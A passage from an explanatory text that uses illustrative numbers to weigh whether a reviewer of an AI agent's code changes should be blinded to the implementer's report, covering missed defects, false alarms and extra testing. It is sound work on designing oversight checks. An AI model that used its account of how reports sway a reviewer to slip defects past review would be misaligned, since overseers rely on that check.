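Whether blinding is worth these drawbacks depends on the consequences of missing defects and of flagging sound changes. Suppose the team in the pagination example reviews 1,000 changes, of which 300 are defective, and its reviewer has the illustrative rates used earlier. When blinded, the reviewer catches 80% of defects and flags 30% of sound changes. When it sees the report, it catches 65% of defects, and it flags 17% of sound changes if the report shifts its threshold or 30% if the report reduces its discrimination.

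As before, a missed defect creates six more units of work than one caught in review. A false alarm creates one unit if the developer can quickly dismiss it, or four if it starts a long investigation.

| Review | Missed defects | False alarms | Cost, easy false alarms | Cost, expensive false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 60 | 210 | 570 | 1,200 |
| With report: threshold shift | 105 | 119 | 749 | 1,106 |
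| With report: lost discrimination | 105 | 210 | 840 | 1,470 |

If the report makes the reviewer worse at telling good work from bad, blinding pays at any price, because it prevents 45 missed defects and adds no false alarms. If the report only shifts the threshold, blinding prevents the same 45 missed defects but adds 91 false alarms. It then pays when

45 × (cost of a missed defect) > 91 × (cost of a false alarm),

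which means when a missed defect costs more than about twice as much as a false alarm.

The balance also depends on how many changes are defective. If only 100 of the 1,000 were, blinding would prevent 15 missed defects and add 117 false alarms, so a missed defect would have to be nearly eight times as bad as a false alarm for blinding to be worthwhile. At a ratio of six to one, this team would do better to leave the report in.

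If the report only shifts the reviewer's threshold, the team could show it and instruct the reviewer to flag more readily, instead of blinding the reviewer. If the instruction moved only the threshold, the reviewer could again catch 80% of defects, with about 31% false alarms. This is almost the same result as blinding, but it is hard to adjust a prompt that precisely.

Careless blinding can cancel its own benefit. With easy false alarms, blinding saves 179 units compared with the threshold shift. Suppose it also removes the developer's later instructions, so that the reviewer misses every defect that breaks one of them. For each 1% of all defects that are of this kind, the reviewer misses another 2.4 defects and the team loses 14.4 units. Above about 12%, the team would do better to show the reviewer everything.

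Needless repairs matter less in this example. If the implementer tried to repair every sound change that the reviewer flagged, about a third of those repairs would have to introduce an unnoticed defect before the extra false alarms cancelled the saving.

The team can also show the report after the blinded verdict and let the reviewer withdraw findings. When false alarms are easy to resolve, this helps only if the reviewer withdraws more than six false alarms for every real defect. The blinded reviewer has flagged 240 defective changes and 210 sound ones, so a reviewer that withdrew findings indiscriminately whenever a report was confident would do far more harm than good. The team must therefore require evidence for each withdrawal.

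Finally, the team has to decide when to run an extra test, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a defect is above one in six. After a blinded review, 60 of the 550 approved changes, or about 11%, are still defective, so testing every approved change isn't worthwhile. But the reviewer of the pagination change knows that the agent rewrote the page count and that every test uses 40 orders. Those two facts should put the chance of a defect well above one in six, and a single run with 45 orders would expose the missing page.
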